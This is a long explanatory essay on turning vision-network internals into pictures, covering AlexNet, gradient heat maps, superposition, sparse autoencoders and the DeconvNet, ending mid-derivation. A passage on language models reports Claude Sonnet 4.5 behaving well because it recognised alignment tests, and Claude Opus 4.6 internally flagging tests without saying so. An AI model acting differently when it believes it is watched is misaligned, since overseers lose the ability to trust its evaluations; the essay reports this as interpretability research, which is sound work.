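# Why researchers turn the inner workings of vision networks into pictures, and how far the pictures can be trusted

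## How a vision network works and why it is called a black box

A vision network is a computer program that takes an image as a grid of numbers and returns a judgement about it, most often a label such as "leopard". It computes the label from the image through a long chain of multiplications and additions. An automatic training procedure set the numbers used in that chain, using photographs that people had already labelled. Anyone with a copy of the network can print all of these numbers, but they explain almost nothing when read directly. In 2009 Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal synthesised images that strongly excited chosen parts of a network, and researchers have since found many other ways to turn the arithmetic into pictures. Any such picture leaves out some of the arithmetic, so judging it takes some knowledge of how the network computes.

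### From pixels to a label

AlexNet is small by today's standards but has all the usual parts. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes how Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled web images, to choose among 1,000 categories. A variant won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

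AlexNet takes in a photograph, say of a leopard, as a square of 224 × 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 150,528 numbers. The first layer has 96 filters. Each filter is a small block of weights, 11 pixels by 11 pixels by 3 colours, or 363 weights. The network lays the filter over one corner of the photograph, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products along with a constant. If the sum is negative, the network replaces it with zero, a step known as ReLU (for "rectified linear unit"). The result is an activation, a single number that is large when that patch of the photograph matches the pattern of the weights. The network then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation, until the filter has covered the whole photograph. This sliding is the "convolution" in "convolutional network". Because the weights stay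 the same at every position, a filter tuned to a slanting edge gives a high activation wherever such an edge appears.

One such sum at one position is a neuron. The same neuron repeated across all positions is a channel, and "unit" covers both.

Each of the other four convolutional layers does the same kind of sum on the activations of the layer before it. After three of the five convolutional layers, AlexNet also pools the activations, keeping only the largest in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood. This shrinks the grid and loses some detail about position. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. The last has 1,000 neurons, each of which outputs the class score for one category. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of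 the results. For a leopard in the test set, the only other labels to which AlexNet gave more than a negligible probability were other kinds of cat.

First-layer filters can be printed as pictures without projection because their weights correspond to red, green and blue pixel values. Krizhevsky and colleagues printed their network's 96 first-layer filters as small colour pictures and found stripes of various widths and angles, along with coloured blobs. Second-layer filters cannot be printed this way, because each is a block of 5 × 5 × 48 weights that multiply activations, and the 48 channels do not correspond to colours.

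### Gradients for weights and gradients for pixels

AlexNet has 60 million weights, and they start out as small random numbers. Training then repeats one cycle. The network labels a batch of 128 photographs; a formula measures the error, which is large when the correct labels received low probabilities; and a procedure called back-propagation works backwards from the last layer to the first, finding for every weight how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. The collection of these rates of change is the gradient. Each weight *w* then moves a little in the direction that lowers the error *L*:

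v ← 0.9·v − 0.0005·ε·w − ε·∂L/∂w

w ← w + v

Here ε is the step size, which began at 0.01. The first term carries over some of the previous step, the second pulls every weight slightly towards zero, and the third adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error. About 90 passes through the photographs took five to six days on two graphics cards.

The same backward calculation can show how changing the pixels, rather than the weights, would affect the network's output. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) kept a trained network fixed and calculated how much the score for a class would change if each pixel of the image changed slightly. For a photograph the size of AlexNet's input, a single backward pass produces 150,528 results, one for each number in the photograph.

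In a much simpler model, where the score *S* of an image *I* is a weighted sum of its pixels, S = w·I + b, the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A weighted sum also approximates a deep network's score for images close to a given photograph, though the network overall is nothing like a weighted sum. The weights in that approximation are the gradient ∂S/∂I, so their sizes indicate how much each pixel matters to the score. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value across the three colours at each pixel and laid the result over the photograph as a heat map. They also started from a blank image and repeatedly adjusted it along the gradient to build a picture with a high score for a chosen class.

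A gradient is a slope, so it describes only the effect of small changes to the original photograph. It shows how slightly darker spots would affect the leopard score, but it may be a poor guide to how the score would change if the leopard were removed.

Many later networks have no sliding filters. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes one of them, the vision transformer, which is adapted from language processing. It cuts the image into fixed square patches, so a 224 × 224 photograph yields 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The network multiplies the 768 numbers in each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector, then adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The layers that follow alternate between self-attention and a small network that processes each patch's vector separately. In self-attention, each vector takes in information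 from every other patch, however distant, in proportions the network computes for each image. A transformer has to learn from examples nearly all of what is built into a convolutional network, namely that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same wherever it appears. When trained on ImageNet alone, the vision transformer did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size, but with 14 million to 300 million training images it matched or beat them. Its three versions had between 86 million and 632 million weights. Gradients with respect to pixels can be computed for transformers too, so most kinds of projection also work on them.

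### Open numbers without meanings

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophy paper, reports the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between two kinds of black box. A model can be a black box because its owners keep it secret or because it is too complicated for anyone, including its owners, to follow. A program that courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending is the first kind, since its documentation indicates that people could follow the model if they had access to it. A vision network with published weights is the second kind, because anyone can inspect every number in it but the whole is too complicated to follow.

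Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, calls a network inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does. (Training-opacity is the separate problem of saying how the training data led to these particular weights.) To find which kind of complexity causes inference-opacity, Søgaard takes a model that everybody finds transparent, adds one suspect property, and checks whether the model is still transparent. Adding non-linear steps leaves it transparent, since ReLU is no harder to understand than a tax that applies only above a threshold. Making the model very large does make it opaque, because a person can follow a short list of nested if-then rules but not a million of them, even though each rule still makes sense by itself.

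A single weight in a network also has no meaning by itself. Søgaard lists reliance on "parameters whose semantics is undefined" as another common property of deep networks, and treats size as the source of inference-opacity. Pictures are a more promising way to address the missing semantics than the size, because they may suggest what one unit responds to but cannot reduce the number of weights, which can be 60 million.

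In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) challenge the usual view of neural networks as black boxes. They studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network from Google also known as GoogLeNet, and traced in its weights how one unit detects cars. The unit adds up evidence for wheels in the lower part of the image region it covers and for car windows in the upper part. Their evidence suggests that a weight can be read once someone knows what the two units it connects respond to. That knowledge is hard to get. They had spent thousands of hours on individual neurons, yet by their own account had only scratched the surface of one vision model, and they relied on projections for part of what they knew about the units. The weights are readable only as far as the units are understood, and mistakes about the units carry over into the reading of the weights.

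### Units that respond to several things

Some units respond to several unrelated things, which complicates the search for their meanings. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal *Distill*, give a well-known example from the same network, unit 55 of a layer named mixed4e. When they synthesised several images for this unit at once, with a rule that pushed the images to differ from one another, they got cats, foxes and cars. Three years later, Olah and colleagues described the unit as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They ruled out a hidden common element, such as a face-like arrangement of headlights, because the synthesised images contain distinct whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bodywork. The two descriptions differ slightly, which suggests how hard it is to list everything a unit responds to. *PURE*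 (2024) reports another such unit, which responds to both printed letters and orcas.

Researchers call such units polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature a combination of units. For example, if each feature switches on two of four units, there are six possible pairs, so the four units can represent six features. If "car" is units 1 and 2, a later layer can detect it by adding those two activations and subtracting the other two. A car then scores 2, and each of the other five features scores zero or less. The scheme breaks down when several features occur together, but few photographs contain every feature at once. Each unit also responds to three unrelated features, so a picture of what excites unit 1 shows a mixture of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a review,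 likens a polysemantic network to a compressed copy of a much larger one in which each neuron has a single meaning.

Olah and colleagues saw something like this between two layers of InceptionV1. One layer contains the clean car detector built from wheel and window detectors. The next layer has no such unit and spreads the car signal over several units that mostly detect dogs. Such mixtures also make weights hard to interpret, because a connection between two units with five meanings each could reflect 25 different connections between meanings.

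A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo the mixing. It takes a layer's activations as a list of numbers *x* and computes a longer list *h*, with one entry for each candidate feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), an earlier review, gives this step as h = ReLU(W·x + b), where *W* is a table of learned weights and *b* a list of constants. The autoencoder then rebuilds the original activations by multiplying each feature's fixed direction by its value in *h* and adding the results. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the values in *h*. The second penalty discourages using many features at once, so training favours directions that occur one or a few at a time, like the six pairs in the toy case.

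Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to five early layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as units. One unit responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into one feature for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a fault of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on active features. The third feature grew weaker and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the list of features depends partly on a setting the researcher picks.

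Gorton presents the splits as examples in a very early report, without making a systematic case, and they do not include unit 55, which is in a later layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) provides broader evidence for the same effect. It scores units for having a single meaning, in networks trained on images together with text, and finds more high-scoring units in the autoencoders than in the original layers, especially when the autoencoder is wide and few features may be active at once. The autoencoder does not label its features, so researchers still need pictures to interpret them, but the pictures now show what activates a feature instead of an original unit. Gorton used photographs that activated each feature to varying degrees and images synthesised to activate it.

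### Three families of projection

There are three kinds of projection. The first takes the activations that a photograph caused somewhere in the network and sends them back down through the layers until they form an image again. The second starts from a unit and synthesises an image that strongly activates it, usually by changing pixels step by step along the gradient. The third, the heat map, marks the parts of a photograph that mattered to the network's answer. A synthesised image is not tied to any particular photograph, whereas the other two kinds describe what happened with one photograph and may not hold for another.

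The families use many of the same calculations. Simonyan and colleagues compared the gradient, one type of layer at a time, with the deconvolutional network (DeconvNet), a method by Zeiler and Fergus for sending activations back to pixels. At a convolution, both methods apply the same filter, flipped. At a pooling step, both return the signal to the position that had the largest activation. They differ only at ReLU, where the gradient blocks the signal at positions where the photograph produced no activation, while the DeconvNet blocks any negative part of the returning signal.

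### Two meanings of "faithful"

People who call a projection faithful may mean either of two things. The weaker claim is that the picture excites the unit, which anyone can check by feeding the picture to the network and reading the activation. A synthesised image is almost guaranteed to pass this test because it was made by searching for high activation, so passing proves little. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report that a search with no constraints produces an image full of noise that strongly excites the unit, though a person can make out almost nothing in it.

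The stronger claim is that the picture shows how the unit responds to ordinary photographs, and understanding a network requires faithfulness in this sense. A picture can excite a unit without being faithful in this way. A synthesised cat face may strongly excite unit 55, for example, but someone who had seen only that picture would not expect the unit to respond to photographs of cars as well, which it does. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) propose a further test. They argue that if a synthesised image explains how a network processes photographs of cats, it should activate much the same units through the layers as those photographs do. An image can produce a high activation in the last layer and still fail this test.

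A heat map is supposed to explain an answer the network has already given for a photograph, but the pixels it marks may not be the ones that produced that answer. Real photographs that strongly activate a unit, known as dataset examples, are direct evidence of how the unit responds to photographs. However, if the photograph is of a dog on a lawn, the high activation alone does not show whether the unit responded to the dog or the lawn.

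## What the pictures are meant to achieve

How faithful a picture has to be depends on its use. An engineer looking for a fault can work with a rough picture, because they can test whether the repaired network performs better. A patient who is given a heat map as the reason for a diagnosis has no such test. Researchers have made these pictures to repair networks, check what a network learned, discover how it computes, explain decisions to the people they affect, let outsiders inspect a model, and study brains.

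### Repair, checking and discovery

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, asked how to check that a network "has correctly learned the right features". Their example was a fork, which needs a handle and two to four tines but can have any shape, size or colour. Researchers train a network only by showing it labelled photographs, and hope it learns what matters and ignores the rest. The post's authors suggested generating a picture of the network's representation of a fork to see what it had learned. When they did this for dumbbells, the pictures showed arms attached to them, and they wrote that visualisation can help to correct such "training mishaps".

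To serve as a check, a picture would have to show both which features the network requires and which do not matter. A single image cannot show the latter. If the synthesised fork is silver, a viewer cannot tell whether the network would also recognise a green plastic one. Several varied images would help, as would testing the network on photographs of plastic forks.

A picture can be less reliable and still be useful when the goal is to repair a network. Zeiler and Fergus, for instance, redesigned the early layers of AlexNet after studying projections of them. They could judge the new design by its error rate, so the pictures only had to suggest a change worth trying. A successful repair is weak evidence that the picture was faithful, since a misleading picture can also prompt a good change.

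Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could also find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, detect faulty mechanisms that invalidate a model's outputs, and predict problems before they arise. Prediction is the most demanding of these aims, because what a picture shows about the network must be true for images that nobody has tried yet. Lee and colleagues therefore ask that interpretability produce falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims.

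Other researchers mainly want to know how a network does what it does. In *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks*, Olah (2018) observed that networks can learn to recognise images far more accurately than any program people write directly, yet nobody knows exactly how they decide whether a dog is a retriever, a beagle or a German shepherd. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) explained that being told "neuron 538 fired a little bit" does not help even an expert, but that attaching a synthesised image to the neuron lets people describe the same event as "the floppy ear detector fired".

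Olah and Satyanarayan also thought that the previous year's work on visualising neurons had missed something important, namely how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice. So they traced how detecting a floppy ear raised the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". Discovery therefore needs both a picture that correctly shows how a unit responds to ordinary photographs and a measurement of the unit's effect on later layers, which no picture of the unit contains. If the floppy-ear unit also responded to folded cloth, the explanation would fail for photographs that contain it.

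### Reasons for people outside the laboratory

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) says that explanations serve a social purpose by helping people understand one another's decisions and building trust, as when a doctor explains a therapy to a patient. Explanations are also indispensable for verifying that a decision was correct. The paper's main concern is medical diagnosis, where a wrong decision can threaten a life and a professional needs some way to check the system's decision.

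A radiologist can compare the region that a heat map marks with the region that looks diseased, but a patient usually cannot and has to trust that the marked region was the reason for the network's answer. Both need a picture that shows what produced the answer for a particular image, so a synthesised image of what the network associates with "pneumonia" in general is of little use. This is why developers of medical systems have mostly offered heat maps.

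Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a narrow legal right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about someone on the output of a high-risk system in one of the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. Critical infrastructure is also listed, but the right does not cover it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

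That wording does not require a view of the network's internals, and a heat map alone would hardly satisfy it, since it does not describe the procedure or the part a human played in it. The right may also not cover the medical cases that motivate so much of the research. AI in medical devices generally counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act, so a patient whose X-ray a network misread would often have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

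Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the right applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for those in Annex III. Because the right depends on which systems count as high-risk, a postponement could delay it in practice. Anyone relying on the 2026 date may want to check for amendments.

Outsiders may also want to inspect a model when no particular decision is in dispute. The need is greatest when a company publishes a trained network but not the training photographs. Yahoo did this with a filter for pornographic images, which the researcher Gabriel Goh then examined by synthesising images from it. A picture would have to show what the network learned even if the people who trained it gave no help. Outsiders also need to be able to make the pictures themselves, because an owner who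 chooses which pictures to publish can choose flattering ones. Most projections need gradients, and computing gradients requires the weights, so outsiders can't make these projections for a network that is only available through a website.

### Why the medium is an image

People can read the input to a vision network because it is an image. The activations of a middle layer have no such familiar form, so researchers project them back to pixels, the one form in the network that people can read.

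A projection is also in the same format as the network's input, so researchers can check it by feeding it back into the network and measuring what happens. A bar chart of activations might be easier to draw, but it can't be checked this way.

However, the pictures are readable partly because of constraints that researchers add. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that starting from random noise and adjusting the image towards "banana" did not work very well by itself. It worked once they added a simple natural-image prior, which required the image to have statistics similar to those of natural images, such as correlations between neighbouring pixels.

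Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, based an objection on this point. People who say they understand a network intuitively usually mean that they have seen something, but a network's internal states must be interpreted twice before there is anything to see.

One step is to reduce the number of dimensions. A layer's activity is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which is unlike anything in ordinary experience. Even distance tends to lose its meaning there, because the points are all nearly the same distance apart. To be made visible, the space has to be represented in three dimensions or fewer. Offert grants that mathematics limits how much this can distort the space, but insists that the reduction is already an interpretation.

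The other approach is regularisation, which means adding constraints such as the natural-image prior. With these constraints, the search returns a recognisable image instead of noise, but the image represents the network's state in terms of natural photographs.

Offert calls the internal states "non-concepts", meaning that they have no equivalent in the world and that people can describe them only by way of things they are not. The clearest example is a word-embedding model, which turns each word into a point in space and can answer questions such as what is to "woman" as "king" is to "man". The best answer is often a point between two words, where no word exists, so the model returns a ranked list of the point's neighbours. Offert suspects that images synthesised for a unit are likewise the nearest recognisable things to something that has no picture. Offert advises against presenting a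 single image as the representation of an internal state, and suggests showing many images where intuition is needed at all, but doesn't expect this to solve the problem in general.

The argument about regularisation is the stronger of the two, because fur in a synthesised image could have come from either the unit or the prior. The argument about dimensions fits scatter plots of activations better than it fits synthesised images. A synthesised image has a dimension for every colour value of every pixel, so the screen hardly limits what it can show. Information is lost earlier, when the researcher picks one unit from a layer and one image from all those that would excite it.

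A picture that depends on someone's interpretation of the data can still be right, but looking at it cannot settle whether it is. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) reached a similar view from inside the field in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argued that research on heat maps and single neurons had relied so heavily on intuition that it risked illusory progress, and had sometimes already led to misleading conclusions. They wanted researchers to keep their intuitions but turn them into hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Neuroscientists had run such an experiment the year before.

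### Showing the pictures to mice

Since the early twentieth century, physiologists have tried to find the stimulus that makes a given neuron respond most. In the classical description by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, neurons in the primary visual cortex (the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes) respond most to an edge or stripe at a particular angle. Researchers usually model this stimulus as a Gabor pattern, a small patch of parallel stripes that fades out towards its border.

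Testing whether this is the best stimulus is hard because an experimenter can only record from a neuron for long enough to try a few thousand of the astronomically many possible images. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most*, got around this limit by searching for the best stimuli in a computer model of the neurons and then showing the resulting images to the animal.

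On the first day, the researchers showed 5,000 natural images to each of five awake mice, half a second per image, while a microscope recorded the activity of more than 2,000 neurons per mouse in the primary visual cortex. They showed another 100 images ten times each to test the model and measure how consistently each neuron responded. Overnight they trained a convolutional network to predict the responses. It had three convolutional layers shared by all the neurons and a separate set of output weights for each neuron, and it took account of where the mouse was looking, how wide its pupils were and whether it was running. Noise in the recordings limited how well any model could predict them, and the network achieved 77.8% of the best possible performance.

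For each mouse, they then chose 150 neurons that responded reliably and that the model predicted reasonably well. They applied activation maximisation to the model of each neuron, starting from a random image and changing its pixels step by step along the gradient, with some regularisation, until the predicted response stopped rising. The resulting images had sharp corners, checkerboards, curved strokes and irregular dotted textures, and did not look much like Gabor patterns. Different random starting points led to much the same image for a given neuron.

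Over the following days, Walker and colleagues showed these images, matched for average brightness and contrast, to the same neurons in the same mice. They compared the responses with those to four kinds of control image. The first was the neuron's linear receptive field, which is the best image according to a model of the same design without the non-linear steps. The second was the best Gabor pattern found by a fine-grained search. The third and fourth came from the most exciting of 5,000 new photographs, either masked to the size and position of the synthesised image or shown whole.

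| Control image | Neurons compared | Responded more to the synthesised image | Significantly more to the synthesised image | Significantly more to the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750, in five mice | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150, in one mouse | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, masked | 150, in one mouse | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Best photograph, whole | 150, in one mouse | 102 | 62 | 11 |

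This is a better test than the same procedure gives on an artificial network, where a synthesised image is almost bound to excite the unit it was made for. Walker and colleagues used a model to synthesise the images but measured the responses in mice. The images could have failed to excite the neurons as predicted, because networks do not necessarily predict well for images whose statistics are not typical of their training data. The model's predictions for these images correlated with the measured responses at 0.68 on average.

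There is also some evidence that the pictures are faithful in the stronger sense. The masked photographs that excited a neuron most looked very similar to the image synthesised for it, which suggests that the corners and textures were not just an artefact of the search. According to the model, on average only 1.6% of the 5,000 photographs produced more than half the response of the synthesised image, and 0.04%, or about two photographs, produced more than three quarters.

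Walker and colleagues picked neurons that their models could predict, so the result may not extend to the ones they left out. Three of the four comparisons also come from a single mouse, and the margin over the best photographs is much less decisive than the margin over Gabor patterns.

Walker and colleagues used both synthesised images and linear receptive fields as templates, predicting a neuron's response to a photograph from how well the photograph matched each one. The linear receptive fields predicted the responses better, even though they excited the neurons less. The image that excites a neuron most is therefore not necessarily the best guide to how it responds to other images. Walker and colleagues attribute this to the neurons' non-linear responses. Artificial units also respond non-linearly, so the result bears on synthesised images of them too.

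*Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, published by another team in the same year (2019), describes a related experiment on neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a later stage of the visual system. A generative network generated the images shown, and the neurons' responses guided the next round of images. Because the experiment used no model of the neurons, it avoided the errors such a model could introduce. But the search could only reach images that the generative network can produce, so Offert's point about priors still applies.

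### Whether testing behaviour is enough

All of these aims assume that looking inside a network is worth the trouble. Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, argued that machine learning does not need interpretability in a 2017 panel at the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS), listed as *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana*. He compared it to medicine, where people took aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked and new drugs are approved after passing trials in stages. *AI in Healthcare*, a post by Nabla, which sells AI software to doctors, quotes LeCun making the same argument on another occasion: "Testing and clinical trials is really where the answer is".

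There are good reasons to judge a medical network by trials more than by pictures. A trial measures whether patients do better, which is what people care about, while a picture is at best indirect evidence of that. If a network reads X-rays correctly for patients in many hospitals, a puzzling heat map is a poor reason to withdraw it.

Caruana's main counterexample, retold in the magazine *Nautilus*, came from a hospital. Researchers trained several models on patient records to predict which people with pneumonia were likely to die. One model, a system of readable rules, learned that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in the records because the hospital gave pneumonia patients with asthma extra care. Using the rule to decide which patients could safely go home would have taken that care away. Caruana and colleagues reasoned that the neural networks had certainly learned the same thing from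 the same data, but that it might have been hard to find in a network.

Testing the models on more records from the same hospital would not have exposed the mistake. Those records also reflect the extra care, so the bad rule makes the predictions more accurate. A clinical trial would probably have exposed it, since asthma patients would have started to do badly, and this partly supports LeCun's position. The disagreement is then about how much harm is done in finding a fault. A trial finds it only after patients are hurt, whereas researchers can read a rule without harming anyone. The case for looking inside is much weaker for a program that plays Go, where losing a game does no harm. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the NeurIPS description of the symposium that hosted the debate, gives self-driving cars as another hard case, because their mistakes are rare but serious and a test may not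 include them.

The asthma story supports readable models more directly than it supports pictures, though, because people found the fault through a written rule in a model they could follow from the start. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, Caruana says that the most accurate models are usually the least intelligible, and argues that this limits how accurate a model can be while still being safe to use in healthcare. A projection would loosen that limit only if it could reveal something as specific as "asthma lowers risk" in a network that has no written rules.

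Research on language models has since produced a different reply to LeCun. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but largely because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The behavioural tests had stopped working, and the researchers needed access to the activations to find out how much misbehaviour the tests were missing. Image classifiers do not recognise that they are being tested, so the asthma case remains the closer parallel for vision networks.

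### From full accounts to translation into text

Failures of this kind have changed what at least one leading laboratory wants from interpretability. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to obtain. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for people to read, and investigations into misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

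Lindsey reports better progress with translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way of doing this. One copy of the language model under study is trained to turn an activation vector into a written description, and a second copy is trained to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. The team corroborated its findings with independent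 methods.

Language models take in text, so researchers use text to make their activity readable, just as they use pictures for vision networks. Offert's objection also applies here. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, the training doesn't reward descriptions for being faithful or even understandable, and a language model writes fluent sentences whether or not they are true. For vision networks, text would also lose detail that an image keeps. "Irregular dotted texture" fairly describes what excited some of the mouse neurons, but nobody could redraw the stimulus from it.

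A year earlier, Nanda and colleagues had described a similar change in the focus of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and towards problems on which they could measure progress.

Some researchers still seek fuller accounts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most neurons are legible after all. Cammarata helped find the best-known example of superposition, a car signal in InceptionV1 that appeared to spread over dog units, but now considers it a misreading because no later unit recovers the signal from that combination. Versions of the network with newer architectural features, but the same size and training data, had easily interpretable neurons throughout. In the last layer, 99–100% of neurons were easily interpretable, compared with almost none in the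 original.

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, researchers could learn more from a picture of a single unit than they would expect from the superposition account, at least in networks with the newer design. Cammarata still gets messy deep layers when retraining the original InceptionV1 design. A laboratory could respond by designing its next network differently, but an outsider inspecting a finished network has to work with the units it already has.

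## AlexNet: sending a photograph's activations back to pixels

The year after AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) of New York University used pictures of its inner layers to find faults in its design. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, they wrote that people could only improve such networks by trial and error until someone knew why they worked. They proposed looking inside the networks with the DeconvNet, their method for sending activations back to pixels.

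### How the DeconvNet works

Suppose a photograph of a dog strongly activates one neuron in the fifth layer. Zeiler and Fergus run the photograph through the network and record every layer's activations. They keep that neuron's activation and set all the others in its layer to zero. They then reverse the network's steps, starting from the last.

Pooling is the hardest step to reverse, because it keeps only the largest activation in each neighbourhood. The DeconvNet therefore records the position of each largest activation in a "switch" as the image passes forward through the network. If the largest of nine activations was in the top right corner, then on the way back to pixels the DeconvNet puts the returning value there and sets the other eight positions to zero.

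Next, the DeconvNet rectifies the returning signal by replacing negative values with zero, because ReLU ensures that activations in the original network are never negative. It then applies the filters. A filter in the original network combines a block of values into one weighted sum, and the DeconvNet flips that filter to spread one value over a block in proportion to the same weights. The DeconvNet repeats these steps for each layer until it reaches the pixels, without any further training.

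The switches come from one photograph, so the projection of one activation looks like a small piece of that photograph, with some parts stronger than others. To see what a channel responds to more generally, Zeiler and Fergus found its nine strongest activations in a set of 50,000 photographs, projected each one separately, and printed the projections beside the matching pieces of the photographs. Channels in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Channels in the third layer responded to textures such as mesh, and those in the fourth to dogs' faces and birds' legs. Some channels in the fifth layer responded to whole objects, such as keyboards, in many positions.

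The projections sometimes added information that the photographs lacked. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine pieces of photograph seemed to have little in common, but the projections all showed the grass in the background. As with the dog on the lawn, the photographs alone could not have shown what the channel was responding to.

### Repairing the first two layers

Zeiler and Fergus found two faults in AlexNet's early layers. Most first-layer filters responded to very fine or very coarse patterns, and few to anything in between. The projections from the second layer contained aliasing, the false patterns that come from sampling an image too coarsely, such as the shimmer of a striped shirt on television. They blamed the aliasing on the first layer's large stride, the four-pixel step by which it moves its filters.

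Zeiler and Fergus shrank AlexNet's first-layer filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and cut the stride from four pixels to two. The first-layer filters became more distinct, fewer of them were "dead", and the aliasing in the second layer disappeared. Researchers can view first-layer filters directly, so they needed the projection only to find the aliasing.

The revised network also made fewer mistakes than the copy of AlexNet that Zeiler and Fergus had trained. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 16.5% of the validation photographs, down from 18.1%, and its single best guess was wrong for 38.4%, down from 40.5%.

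The pictures may not account for all of this improvement. AlexNet was split across two graphics cards, which left out many of the connections in its third, fourth and fifth layers, and the revised network put them back. Halving the stride also applies each first-layer filter at about four times as many positions, so the revised network does more computation on each photograph. Zeiler and Fergus report no run that changes only the stride and the filter size. They also widened the middle layers, which lowered the error a little further, to 16.0%, but they cite no picture as the reason for that change. Still, the aliasing is better evidence for the picture than the error rate is, because it was a specific fault with a plausible cause and it disappeared when they removed that cause.

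Zeiler and Fergus also checked their projections by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording how the activity of the fifth layer's most active channel changed. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the part of the photograph that appeared in the projection. They concluded that the projection corresponds to what really stimulates the channel.

When the face of a Pomeranian was covered, the network changed its label to "tennis ball", because there was also a ball in the picture. In a photograph of a car, the most active channel responded to the lettering on the car, but the label depended most on the wheel. A correct projection of the most active channel back to pixels can therefore be a poor explanation of the label.

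The grey square tests only whether the projection comes from the right part of the photograph. A method that simply copied that part would also pass, so the test can't show whether the details in the projection come from the network.

### Whether the detail comes from the photograph

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argued that the DeconvNet is, roughly, copying the input image, and that guided backpropagation does the same. Guided backpropagation is a popular method that combines the DeconvNet with the gradient. At each ReLU, it blocks the signal where there was no activation, as the gradient does, and where the signal is negative, as the DeconvNet does. Its pictures are much cleaner than heat maps of the gradient, but they barely change when a different class is selected.

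Nie and colleagues began with a small network that had learned nothing. It has one convolutional layer followed by a fully connected layer that outputs the class scores, and all its weights are random numbers, as likely to be negative as positive. For a patch *y* of the photograph, guided backpropagation from one class score produces a sum over the filters:

Σᵢ max(Vᵢ, 0) · wᵢ · [wᵢ·y > 0]

Here wᵢ is a filter, and Vᵢ is the weight that connects the filter's activation at this patch to the class score. The bracket is 1 if the filter responded to the patch and 0 otherwise.

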